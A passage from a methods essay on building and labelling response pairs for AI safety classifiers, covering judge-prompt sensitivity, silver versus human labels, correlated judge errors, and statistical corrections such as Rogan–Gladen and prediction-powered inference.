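The same ratio could be useful to people who build response pairs, because it shows whether the original model would write the edited model's compliant answer occasionally or almost never. Calculating it requires access to the model's parameters, so the method doesn't work with models available only through a provider's service.

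### Reporting, matching and repeating

The simplest remedy is to report the value of every setting instead of writing "default". A useful record includes the exact text sent to the model after the template has been applied, the software version, and whether each reply ended naturally or hit the limit. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* also checked, for some of its models, that the server processed the same number of tokens as it was sent. This check can catch text that the software adds or drops.

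A builder can also keep only pairs whose answers have similar lengths, but this works poorly when the limits are unequal. In the example with 100 pairs, 70 compliant answers are longer than any refusal could be, so at most 30 pairs could be matched. Even with equal limits, matching tends to select unusually long refusals and unusually short compliant answers. The matched pairs are best reported alongside the full set.

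A few samples are enough to find a model's usual label for a prompt, but finding rare compliance takes hundreds or thousands. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that one response matched the majority label of five 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Using three responses at temperature 1 raised the figure to 94.8%.

The number of attempts should also be the same for both models. If a builder accepts the uncensored model's first answer but samples the safety-trained model 20 times until it gives a clear refusal, only the refusals have been selected for clarity. Applying a fixed rule to both models, such as taking the first of five responses, prevents this.

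A result obtained with fixed settings supports a conclusion about those settings only. To test whether it holds more widely, a builder can regenerate part of the dataset at another temperature, with another system prompt and with a longer limit, each time using the same new settings for both sides. If the judge's accuracy falls sharply, the original result depended on the settings. A builder should also vary the wording of the prompts. Zhou and colleagues found no new unsafe answers when they repeated the original prompts in two models, but rewording or translating the prompts revealed new unsafe answers in all five models they tested. Depending on the model, 5.4% to 13.0% of the prompts got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one of four other versions.

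## How labels are assigned and how well they match human judgement

After generating the responses, a builder has to label each one. Suppose an uncensored model is told to write the sick note but produces two rambling paragraphs about influenza instead. The labelling method determines whether the dataset records this as compliance, and each method leads to different errors.

| Method | What decides the label | Mistake it lets through |
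|---|---|---|
| By construction | the instruction or model behind the response | the model did something else, so the rambling reply stays "compliant" |
| One judge | one model's verdict | the judge's own habits, such as accepting any reply that starts with "Sure" |
| Repeated calls to one judge | the majority of its verdicts | anything the judge misreads every time |
| Several judges | a vote among different models | mistakes the models share |
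| Judges with a human audit | the models' verdict, unless a person checked it and disagreed | mistakes in the responses that nobody checked |

### When the construction fails

A Microsoft corpus shows how much a response can differ from what its prompt was meant to produce. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect eight behaviours that may contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to have emotions or presenting the model as a substitute for human relationships. They generated prompts to elicit each behaviour, collected 47,062 responses from several leading models, and had a judge check each response for all eight behaviours.

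Only 2.7% of the resulting 373,873 labels, about 10,100, were positive, so at most 22% of the responses can have shown the behaviour their prompt targeted. Labelling every response by its prompt's target would have been wrong at least 78% of the time, measured against the judge's labels. This is an extreme case because the prompts only invited the behaviour, whereas an uncensored model told to comply usually tries to. But Young's edited models did try, and a classifier labelled only about half of their answers harmful.

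### One judge and the wording of its prompt

A judge reads the response, so it can catch the rambling reply, but its verdicts also depend on the wording of its instructions. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote twelve judge prompts that shared one definition of harm. Zhang then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 use each prompt to judge six models' responses to HarmBench, a standard set of 400 harmful requests.

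Zhang wrote twelve prompts for the judge. Six asked for a claim-by-claim assessment of the response, and the other six asked for one overall verdict. Three prompts in each group gave the judge an expert persona. Prompts with the same combination of these features differed only in phrasing.

The share of DeepSeek V3's responses that the judge labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge's prompt, a range of 24.2 percentage points. Rephrasing alone, within one combination, changed the share by up to 20.1 points. Averaged over the six models, the full range was 13.4 points and the largest change from rephrasing was 10.8 points. The deliberate changes had less effect, with average harmful rates of 10.7% for claim-by-claim prompts and 13.6% for overall verdicts.

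The effect also depended on the subject. Verdicts on copyright requests swung by 39.6 points, compared with 5.4 or less in every other category. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench, so it probably explains much of the overall swing. Harassment showed no swing, but the judge flagged almost no harassment responses under any prompt, so it is unclear how consistently it would judge harmful ones.

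The agreement between prompts is a more useful figure for someone building response pairs. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.62 across all pairs of prompts, even though the same model judged the same responses. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt wording comes closest to human judgement. A builder can find out by trying several wordings on a small human-labelled sample before labelling the rest.

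### Silver and gold labels in Microsoft's corpus

Calling the same judge several times and taking the majority label removes some of its random errors. Akpinar and colleagues did this with a GPT-5.4 model, using three calls per label at temperature 0.6. If a judge is wrong at random on 10% of calls, the majority of three calls is wrong 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If it instead mislabels the same 10% of responses on every call, the majority label is still wrong for 10% of responses.

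All three calls agreed on 86.8% of the labels, but much of this agreement could be chance because so few labels were positive. The published figures allow a rough correction, assuming that every label had three valid verdicts. The calls split on 13.2% of labels, and only 2.7% had a positive majority, so at least 10.5% had exactly one positive vote. That is about four for every label that ended up positive. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be between 0.12 and 0.33. The judge was much less consistent about which responses showed a behaviour than about the many that clearly lacked it.

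Storing the votes is one way to keep this information. Akpinar and colleagues trained one of their detectors, a small neural network, on the share of positive votes instead of the majority label. It ranked responses about as well as a simpler model trained on majority labels. Since the two models also differed in design, the comparison doesn't show whether training on vote shares helped.

To check the silver labels, a human annotator applied the same written definitions to 644 responses, producing 2,959 labels. The judge's labels matched 92.4% of them, with agreement on individual behaviours ranging from 83.1% to 98.9%. The researchers chose these responses to include more of the rare positive cases, so the overall figure doesn't estimate agreement across the whole corpus.

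In the final test, the researchers applied the silver-labelling procedure to human-labelled responses they had held back. Averaged over the eight behaviours, the judge's precision was 0.801 and its recall 0.779. By the annotator's standard, about a fifth of the judge's positive labels were wrong, and it missed about 22% of the behaviours that were present. These errors are less visible in the 92.4% agreement figure because it also counts agreement that a behaviour was absent.

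Every detector did worst on claims of emotion, with F1 scores between 0.526 and 0.576. The written definition excludes "I'm happy to help" but includes an unqualified "I feel sad about that", which leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

The researchers trained detectors on 90% of the silver data and used the other 10% to choose between versions. They set each detector's cut-offs on 70% of the human-labelled responses and kept the remaining 30% for the final test. They kept all responses to the same underlying test case on the same side of a split, so a detector couldn't score well by recognising a near-copy of a training example.

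Silver labels are used for training, and human labels are kept for setting the cut-off and for the final test, where they matter most. Training needs many labels and can tolerate some errors, while a few hundred good labels are enough to set a cut-off. The final test needs human labels because a detector that had learnt the judge's mistakes would score higher by repeating them on a test with silver labels.

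The best result came from a cascade in which a low-compute classifier screened the responses and the judge checked only those the classifier flagged. The cascade reached an F1 of 0.791, compared with 0.771 for the judge alone, and needed 73% fewer judge calls. The difference in F1 is small for a test of about 190 responses, but a test on silver labels couldn't have shown it, because the judge would have scored almost perfectly against its own labels.

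The researchers excluded role-play from their corpus, so the human check couldn't show whether the judge mistakes role-play for literal claims. On conversations with Replika, a commercial companion chatbot, the judge flagged 26.7% of responses as claims to have a physical body. More than three-quarters of the flagged responses contained actions between asterisks, a common way of writing role-play.

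### Votes among different models

Different models are less likely to make the same mistakes than repeated calls to one model. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen et al., 2026) used five models to label a safety benchmark in 13 language settings, which includes safe and unsafe responses to the same requests. Each model judged whether an item broke a rule drawn from AI regulations or policy documents. The benchmark includes only items on which at least four models agreed.

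Dropping items on which the five models disagree removes many doubtful labels, but it also removes items that models find hard to classify. A judge may therefore score better on the remaining items than it would on the unfiltered set. Items that all five models misread in the same way stay in the set with the wrong label.

Human annotators agreed with BabelSafe's labels 81.6% of the time, but this average combines three kinds of prompt with responses. Agreement was 88.1% for simple prompts, 82.8% for each of the two harder kinds, and 72.6% for responses, which is the relevant figure for response pairs. Agreement on responses rises to 82.7% when the researchers compare the label with the majority view of ten annotators instead of with each individual. The sample contained 20 responses per language setting, or 260 in all.

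Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower agreement to their deliberate choice of borderline responses, but they also labelled prompts and responses separately, which may have contributed. The judges' instructions include one text and one rule, but not the request that a response answers. The annotators seem to have received the same information. A response such as "Yes, two days off would be believable" is hard to judge without knowing that someone asked for help with a fake sick note.

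Adding judges doesn't help much if they disagree about what "safe" means. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge responses to two groups of requests. The first group contained requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, and the second involved violence, crime and similar subjects. They measured the models' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa and works with any number of raters.

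On the English responses about violence and crime, alpha was 0.90 for whether the model had refused and 0.60 for whether the response was safe. On the regulated requests, alpha for safety was −0.04, slightly worse than chance, although the judges' verdicts matched 73.8% of the time. Most judges rated nearly all of these responses safe, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of them unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. A majority vote would overrule Haiku, but whether it should is a policy question the builder needs to settle in the judges' instructions.

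The same study shows why a judge's consistency is not evidence of its accuracy. GPT-4o-mini gave the same safety verdict to every response on the regulated requests, in all six languages. These verdicts were perfectly consistent, but they could not help the builder tell safe responses from unsafe ones. GPT-4o-mini was also judging responses it had written.

### Two judges who read one word differently

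Judges can disagree more because a label is vague than because a response is difficult to assess. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested how six models respond to harmful and offensive requests in Bangla, written in Bangla script, in the Latin alphabet, or mixed with words from other languages. Two judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, assessed 24,318 responses and recorded whether the model had complied, how much help it gave on a scale from 0 to 3, and whether it had behaved correctly for that kind of request.

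The judges agreed on correct behaviour for 81.9% of responses, with a kappa of 0.56. They agreed on whether the model had complied for only 48.2%, below the 50% expected if two judges answered yes or no at random with equal probability. Kabir and colleagues explain that the judges read the yes/no question differently when a response was partial or redirected the user. In some verdicts, the judge marked the model as having complied but rated its help at 0.

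The judges' instructions may have made this worse. They define the scale and correct behaviour but not "complied", and they call the reader a "safety-compliance judge". A judge could reasonably take "complied" to mean that the model followed the safety policy. That judge would mark a plain refusal to write the sick note as compliant, with a help score of 0, while a judge using the ordinary meaning would answer "no". Both would agree that the model behaved correctly.

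When the two judges disagreed on any of the three fields, a third model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, saw both judgments and decided the label. This happened for 70.6% of responses, so the label usually came from one model, although the procedure looks like a panel. Kabir and colleagues sensibly responded by making correct behaviour their main measure, but their harmful-compliance rates still depend on the disputed field. It would be better to define compliance in the instructions, include examples of a refusal and a partial answer, and run the two judges again on a sample.

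### Deciding what humans should check

Benchmark builders who can't have people read every response can use disagreement between models to choose which ones people read. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Judges the Judges?* for C-SafeQA, a Chinese benchmark of 37,660 responses to risky requests, most of them disguised by techniques such as role-play or encoding. Three models labelled each response "safe", "unsafe" or "disputed", and a fourth reviewed any response on which they disagreed.

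Three safety experts then independently checked a sample of the responses. They read 20% of those on which the three models had agreed, 40% of those with a two-to-one split, and 80% of those given three different labels. The experts' decision replaced the models' label for every response they checked.

This focuses checking on the responses where the models agree least, but unanimous mistakes can easily go uncorrected. Suppose the three models agreed on 30,000 responses and were wrong about 3% of them. Experts checking a fifth of the 30,000 would find about 180 of the 900 mistakes and leave 720 in the dataset. The correction rate among the checked unanimous responses is therefore worth publishing, because readers can use it to estimate how many errors remain in the unchecked ones.

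Different classifiers may make the same mistakes. Yang and colleagues tested seven safety classifiers, including guard models, on C-SafeQA. All seven became worse at detecting unsafe responses when the request hid its meaning in the first characters of successive lines, so a vote among them would probably have missed many of the same responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which Yang and colleagues cite, audited judges against 6,642 human-verified labels and found that they performed much worse on ambiguous responses and on material unlike their usual input.

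A dataset builder can label a response "disputed" instead of forcing a verdict when none is clear. C-SafeQA has 465 disputed responses, and 365 of them come from two of its 21 disguises, both of which use encoded text. An encoded response may be harmful once decoded, or it may be gibberish. Yang and colleagues leave disputed responses out when they calculate error rates.

### Judges that decline to judge

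Some judges are safety-trained models that may refuse to evaluate the material. In Microsoft's corpus, the GPT-5.4 judge did not reliably return verdicts on whether a response encouraged violations of privacy, so Akpinar and colleagues used a DeepSeek model to judge that behaviour. This is a reasonable fix, but a difference between the privacy scores and the scores for the other seven behaviours could now come from either the responses or the change of judge. The corpus also has about 2,600 fewer labels than it would if all 47,062 responses had been labelled for all eight behaviours, and missing verdicts are one possible cause.

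For 51 responses in *BanglaShield*, a provider's filter blocked one of the two judges or the judge returned no valid output, so Kabir and colleagues used the other judge's verdict alone. These were only 0.2% of the responses, but a filter is most likely to block the worst material, which a builder most needs to label correctly.

A judge's refusal can also be recorded as a label by accident. If a program searches the judge's reply for the word "unsafe" and records everything else as "safe", a dangerous response will be labelled safe when the judge replies "I can't help with this". Recording missing verdicts as a separate value prevents this, and counting them for each category and each side of the pair shows whether they are concentrated in one place.

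An uncensored model can also be used as the judge, as Mu did with an uncensored Qwen model. Such a judge should refuse to assess harmful text less often, but it may also be worse at recognising it, since Kabir and Tiganj's models fine-tuned on harmful answers were. Builders should therefore check an uncensored judge against human labels before using it. They should also use a different model from the one that wrote the compliant responses, because otherwise the same error about what counts as a good answer could affect both the response and its label.

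### Whether human labels deserve to be called gold

People agree well on whether a response is a refusal. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025), two annotators labelled 200 responses to ten prompts and agreed on 195, but weaker automatic judges often misclassified replies that mixed caution with help. Harmfulness is much harder to judge, as the WildGuardMix figures showed for both GPT-4 and the human annotators.

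BabelSafe's figures suggest that some of this disagreement is carelessness, which a majority vote tends to correct, and some is a real difference of opinion. If the dataset's labels were all correct and each annotator erred at random 27.4% of the time, the majority of ten people would match the label on about 89% of responses. The actual figure was 82.7%. On some responses, the annotators probably tended towards a different answer from the models', or split because the rule didn't settle the case.

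Neither explanation shows who was right. BabelSafe did not require its annotators to have expertise, although they applied rules about matters such as human oversight and risk management. On a technical subject, a majority of laypeople can tell that a response looks like instructions but not whether the instructions would work, so adding annotators would make the label more stable but not more accurate.

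The human labels in Microsoft's corpus come from one person, so there is no way to calculate how often a second annotator would have agreed. The published figures count the judge as wrong whenever it differs from that annotator. Having a second person label even 100 of the same responses would show how much of the judge's apparent error is ordinary disagreement between people.

Human labels for refusal and compliance count as gold-standard when annotators work from a written definition and more than one person reads each response. Human labels for harmfulness are better treated as the considered opinion of a particular group. If researchers publish the individual votes, others can test a judge separately on clear cases, such as a ten-to-nil vote, and contested ones, such as a six-to-four vote.

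### How the origin of a label gets lost

Later users can take a label's origin into account only if they can find out what it was, and datasets often lose this information as researchers combine and rename them. WildGuardMix is easy to misdescribe because its synthetic training responses, which GPT-4 labelled, share a name with its human-labelled test set. A paper that calls the whole dataset "human-annotated" makes the training labels seem more authoritative than they are, and its readers have no reason to check.

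Terms such as "ground truth" and "gold" add to the confusion. Zhao and colleagues call the consensus of their five models "ground truth". In *BanglaShield*, the judges' instructions refer to each request's "gold safety label", but no annotator assigned those labels individually. Fixed rules converted the categories of six existing datasets into four severity levels. For the harmless requests, Kabir and colleagues used templates to turn negative product reviews into customer-support questions, and labelled them all "safe" without checking them by hand.

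Such rules are easy to apply and inspect, but they give every prompt in a category the same label. In one dataset, for example, every prompt in the mental-health category was labelled "harmful". The judges saw this label along with an instruction that harmful requests normally call for refusal, safe redirection or information that only reduces harm. If one of those prompts was an ordinary request for support, the judges were assessing a good answer by the wrong standard. Calling the label "gold" would also discourage a judge from questioning it.

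*BanglaShield* preserves the evidence needed to find such mistakes. Each record keeps its original label and source, and the researchers released the judges' outputs. C-SafeQA's public records include the final label and the verdicts of the seven systems under test, but not the experts' recorded confidence level or how each response got its label. A user therefore can't tell whether an expert read a response or three models merely agreed about it.

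A few extra fields would solve this problem with little extra work. Datasets could record, for each response, the instruction that produced it, every judge's name, version and verdict, the exact wording of the judge's prompt, the number of people who read the response, and their individual votes. Anyone who merges datasets could then copy these fields along with the label. For the rambling reply about influenza, the fields would show that the model was told to comply, that two of three judges accepted the result, and that no human read it.

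## What label errors do to a reported score

A classifier's reported accuracy is the share of items on which its verdict matches the label. When a label is wrong, the classifier loses credit for a correct verdict or gains credit for making the same mistake. How far this distorts the score depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the classifier errs on the same responses. GPT-4's labels for response harm in WildGuardMix matched the human majority on 82% of audited items. The examples below therefore treat the human majority as correct and assume the silver labels are 82% accurate.

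### Independent errors

Suppose each silver label is right with probability q, the classifier is right with probability a, and their mistakes are unrelated. With only two possible labels, the classifier matches the label when both are right and also when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

If 82% of the labels are correct, a perfect classifier would score only 82%, and a classifier that is right 95% of the time would score 0.95 × 0.82 + 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.788. A reader would think the second classifier fails on 21% of responses, when it fails on 5%.

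Label errors also shrink the measured differences between classifiers. The formula multiplies any true difference by 2q − 1, which is 0.64 here, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 6.4. The better classifier should still score higher, but the smaller gap is harder to distinguish from chance. An evaluator comparing two classifiers on the same items would need about 2.4 times as many items (1/0.64²) to reach the same confidence as with error-free labels.

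### When a classifier repeats the labels' mistakes

A classifier trained on a judge's labels tends to repeat that judge's mistakes, so it is often wrong to assume that the classifier's errors are independent of the label errors. The table compares two classifiers on 100 items, 18 of which have wrong labels. Classifier A's errors are unrelated to the label errors. Classifier B repeats 12 of the 18 wrong labels and makes three other mistakes.

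| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and label both right | 73.8 | 79 |
| Only the classifier right | 16.2 | 6 |
| Only the label right | 8.2 | 3 |
| Both wrong | 1.8 | 12 |
| True accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Measured accuracy | 75.6% | 91% |

The worse classifier wins by more than 15 points. A larger test set wouldn't help, because it would only measure the wrong ranking more precisely. The general formula shows where the advantage comes from:

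measured accuracy = 1 − label error rate − classifier error rate + 2 × share of items on which both are wrong

A score higher than the labels' own accuracy is also a warning sign. If the difference is too large to be chance, more than half of the classifier's errors must coincide with the labels' errors. B, for example, scores 91% against labels that are 82% accurate. A score below 82% doesn't rule out shared errors.

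The correlation between B's errors and the labels' errors is 0.68, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means always on the same items. If A's errors stayed independent of the labels' errors, B would overtake A at a correlation of only about 0.12. If both classifiers' errors had the same correlation with the labels' errors, A would stay ahead up to about 0.73, but at 0.60 it would lead by only half a point, 89.4% to 88.9%. The ranking is most at risk when one classifier is much more similar to the labelling judge than the other is.

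### Whether related models share errors

Models from one family often share training data, architecture and training methods, and developers sometimes train a smaller model on a larger one's output. A weakness that comes from any of these could appear throughout the family.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% for random choices. After allowing for accuracy and other features, the rate was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across companies.

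Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges that marked other models' answers against their own. These judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially related ones, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it matched their own.

Model family matters less in studies of judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority label from 100 human annotators as correct. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs within a family and 0.39 for pairs across families, and each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different companies. The gap between within-family and cross-family pairs was larger on RewardBench, at 0.109.

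Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that errors were less correlated within model families than across them on RewardBench 2, but more correlated on another dataset. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, yet their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench 2 and 0.60 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The correlations among three Gemini models were lower, at 0.42 and 0.32 respectively. A dataset builder who labels responses with one company's best model and tests another company's best model may therefore still give the tested model an advantage.

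Some of this correlation could come from errors in the reference labels. If a human label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right will appear to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of the reference labels, and the average correlation in their main group of ten judges rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But those judges were smaller open models with an average accuracy of about 63%. The three leading models were about 92% accurate on RewardBench 2, so a few wrong reference labels could account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

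The causes are also unclear. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judge. It lists overly literal reading, unstated marking conventions, shared training and disagreement among human raters as possible explanations, but its data can't separate them.

Shared errors also weaken labels that come from a vote. Both Kohli and Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth:

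effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is their average error correlation. Kohli's nine judges had an r of 0.391, so by the formula, averaging them reduces random variation about as much as averaging 2.2 independent judges. This doesn't mean that any two of the judges could replace the panel. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items.

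Counting each judge's vote as a separate observation exaggerates the evidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly sampled 100 response pairs from one part of RewardBench 2, with ten judges voting on each pair. They found a significant difference in 79% of samples when they counted the votes as 1,000 observations, and in 52% when they counted each pair once.

Choosing judges of different abilities may help more than choosing judges from different companies. On RewardBench 2, the leading models' errors correlated only weakly (0.07) with those of the smaller open models. But the smaller models were much less accurate, and adding them doesn't always improve the majority vote. The vote of the three leading models was 93.3% accurate, while that of a mixed panel of eleven was 91.5% accurate.

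### Correcting a reported rate

Often the figure of interest is how frequently a model complies, not how accurate a classifier is. A judge's raw count then includes false alarms and leaves out compliant responses that it missed. Sensitivity is the share of compliant responses the judge flags, and specificity is the share of non-compliant responses it passes. The observed rate is:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

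Rearranging this gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, an observed compliance rate of 20% corrects to (0.20 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or 17.6%. An observed rate of 6% corrects to 1.2%. In the second case, the judge flags 60 of every 1,000 responses, and about 49 of those are false alarms. The model with the lower rate seemed to comply about a third as often as the other, but it actually complies about a fifteenth as often.

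*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. For the judge above, the error changes direction at a true rate of one third. Most safety-trained models comply with direct harmful requests less often than that, so this judge would usually make them look less safe than they are. An observed rate below 5% would give a negative corrected rate, which can happen by chance or because the estimated specificity is too low. Researchers usually report such a result as zero, with an interval.

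The interval matters because the correction amplifies uncertainty about the judge. Suppose the judge reads 10,000 responses and people have labelled 100 compliant and 100 non-compliant examples to estimate its error rates. Lee and colleagues' formula then gives the corrected rate of 1.2% a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity. Labelling 1,000 non-compliant examples instead of 100 would reduce the standard error to about 0.8 points.

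Human labels alone could be as precise here with far less work. If people labelled a random sample of 200 of the new model's responses and ignored the judge, the standard error would also be about 0.8 points, although they would expect to find only two or three compliant responses. Lee and colleagues identify conditions under which human-only evaluation is more precise, and rare compliance combined with an imperfect judge is one such case. For evaluations that do use a judge, they recommend a small pilot, such as ten examples of each kind, to decide which kind needs more labels.

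*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of items that GPT-5.4 had classified as similar or not. It estimated a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 from 164 human-labelled pairs, and its intervals account for the uncertainty in both estimates. The specificity is based on three mistakes in 94 pairs, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate from about 1% to 9%.

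A change in the judge's error rates is a more serious problem. The correction still works when compliant responses are rarer in the new data than in the calibration data, provided the judge recognises compliant responses and refusals as accurately as before. Its accuracy may not stay the same when the calibration data are response pairs. Suppose the judge correctly labels 99% of the blunt refusals in a set of pairs but only 95% of a new model's longer, more helpful refusals. Correcting an observed compliance rate of 6% with the first figure would give 5.6%, when the true rate is 1.2%.

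*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a real example from biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it scored 12.7 points lower on the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened this false gap to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3), because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

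Fiedler therefore recommends checking Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) separately for each model. It was 0.094 for Gemma and 0.382 for Qwen, compared with 0.85 for the judge in the worked example. A J near zero means the judge's verdicts contain almost no information, and dividing by it magnifies every error. Using separate error rates for the two models eliminated a wrong answer that had appeared certain, but the resulting interval was more than 100 points wide.

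### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The method, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced under that name, starts with the average of the silver labels and corrects it by the average difference between gold and silver labels on a human-labelled sample:

estimate = silver mean + mean of (gold − silver)

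Suppose a judge labels 10,000 responses and marks 30% as compliant. People then label 300 of those responses, chosen at random, and disagree with the judge on 54. The judge marked 33 of the 54 as compliant, and the people marked the other 21 as compliant. The average difference is (21 − 33) / 300, or −4 points, so the corrected rate is 26%.

The standard error depends on both samples:

standard error = √(variance of (gold − silver) / n + variance of silver / N)

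There are n = 300 gold labels and N = 10,000 silver labels. The judge and the people agreed on 82% of the sample, which gives the combined estimate a standard error of about 2.5 points. The gold labels alone would also give about 2.5, so the silver labels add almost no precision. At 80% agreement, the combined estimate would be slightly less precise than the gold labels alone.

If the judge instead marks 27% of responses compliant and its labels differ from the human labels on only 15 of the 300, with nine wrongly marked compliant and six wrongly marked non-compliant, the corrected rate is again 26%. The standard error falls to about 1.4 points. Reaching that without the judge would take about 1,000 gold labels.

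A later version of the method, PPI++, weights the silver labels' contribution by how strongly they correlate with the gold labels. In the 82% example, the weight is about 0.52, and the standard error falls from 2.5 to 2.1 points. However, the weight is itself an estimate from the gold sample.

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPI++ can do worse than gold labels alone when its weight is poorly estimated. For normally distributed data, PPI++ does better only if the correlation between silver and gold labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of gold labels. That threshold is about 0.06 with 300 gold labels and 0.24 with 20. The exact condition differs for yes/no labels, but the same problem arises if a builder corrects each category using only a handful of human labels.

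The same approach can undo the ranking reversal described earlier. It starts with each classifier's score against the silver labels and adds the average change in that score when gold labels replace them. On average, this raises A from 75.6% to 90% and lowers B from 91% to 85%. Shared errors don't bias the corrected scores because they show up in the gold sample. With 300 gold labels, however, the basic version is slightly less precise than scoring both classifiers on the gold labels alone, so the silver labels don't help in this comparison.

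Several conditions have to hold for the estimate to be valid:

- The gold items must be a random sample of the responses that the estimate describes. If people check only the cases that look doubtful, the average difference will usually be too large.
- The judge must not have learnt from the gold sample. A builder who tries twelve judge prompts and keeps the one that best matches the 300 labels needs new labels for the correction.
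- The basic standard-error formula treats items as independent. Ten answers to one sick-note request don't count as ten separate requests.
- The gold labels must measure what the study claims to measure. The method moves the estimate towards the annotators' opinion, including any mistake they share.

Random sampling doesn't require every response to have the same chance of selection. C-SafeQA's experts, for example, checked a larger share of the responses on which the models disagreed. If the selection was random within each level of disagreement, evaluators can weight each checked response by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a response with a 20% chance counts five times. Weighting can't correct a sample picked by hand, because the chances of selection are unknown.

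### How many human labels to collect

Researchers commonly label a convenient number of items by hand, report the LLM judge's agreement with those labels, and then rely on the judge. Jane Paik Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, recommends starting from the precision the study needs and keeping the human labels in the final estimate. Researchers first work out how many human labels they would need without a judge, and then how many of those the judge can replace.

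The answer depends on R², the squared correlation between the human ratings and what the judge's ratings predict. If n* is the number of labels a human-only study would need, N the number of responses the judge rates and n the number that people must rate, Kim's formula is equivalent to:

1/n* = 1/N + (1/n − 1/N) × (1 − R²)

For a target n* of 200 and an R² of 0.70, the evaluation needs 65 human ratings if the judge rates 2,000 responses, and about 92 if it rates only 400. However many responses the judge rates, the evaluation needs at least n* × (1 − R²) human ratings, which is 60 here.

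High agreement can correspond to a low R². In the example with 82% agreement, R² is about 0.31, while at 95% agreement it is about 0.76. A builder with 10,000 silver labels would need about 710 gold labels in the first case and 260 in the second to match the precision of 1,000 gold labels alone. Improving the judge's instructions could therefore save more human work than collecting more silver labels.

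Kim also recommends having people label more responses where the judge is less reliable. In one example with two groups of 500 responses and R² values of 0.8 and 0.3, the best plan needs 94 human ratings, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. A plan that concentrates on the wrong group needs 195 for the same precision. Compared with sampling both groups equally, the best plan reduces the number of ratings by at most about 13% in the cases Kim examined, so a builder who doesn't know where the judge is less reliable loses little by sampling evenly.

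These calculations need an estimate of R² from a pilot study. If the pilot is small or contains only easy responses, such as full letters and flat refusals, the estimate will probably be too high and the study will collect too few human labels. Kim advises planning with a deliberately low value or checking a range of values.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides software for calculating how many gold labels a study needs to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. It warns that planners who count silver labels as gold will overestimate their studies' sensitivity.

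A sample large enough for an overall rate may be too small for individual categories. If a builder divided 300 gold labels equally among WildGuardMix's 13 kinds of risk, each would have about 23. With a compliance rate of 26%, the standard error from gold labels alone would be about nine percentage points per category, and silver labels with an R² of 0.31 would reduce it only to about eight. A builder who wants to report separate rates for harassment or malicious code needs to set a target for each one before collecting the labels.

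## What the pairs measure besides compliance

Even if every label in a set of response pairs is correct, a judge can score well without recognising compliance by relying on a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label but isn't what the label describes. In the earlier sick-note pair from two models, Dolphin's prose was such a shortcut. An apology, a closing offer of other help or a difference in length can work equally well.

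Some of these cues also work outside the dataset. Most refusals are short and apologetic whoever writes them, so a judge that relies on apologies will usually be right, except when a model apologises but then complies. Other cues come only from how the pairs were built, such as the unequal length limits described earlier or the stock sentence that RewardBench inserts when no model has refused. A judge that relies on those will do worse on other data.

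### How recognisable a model's writing is

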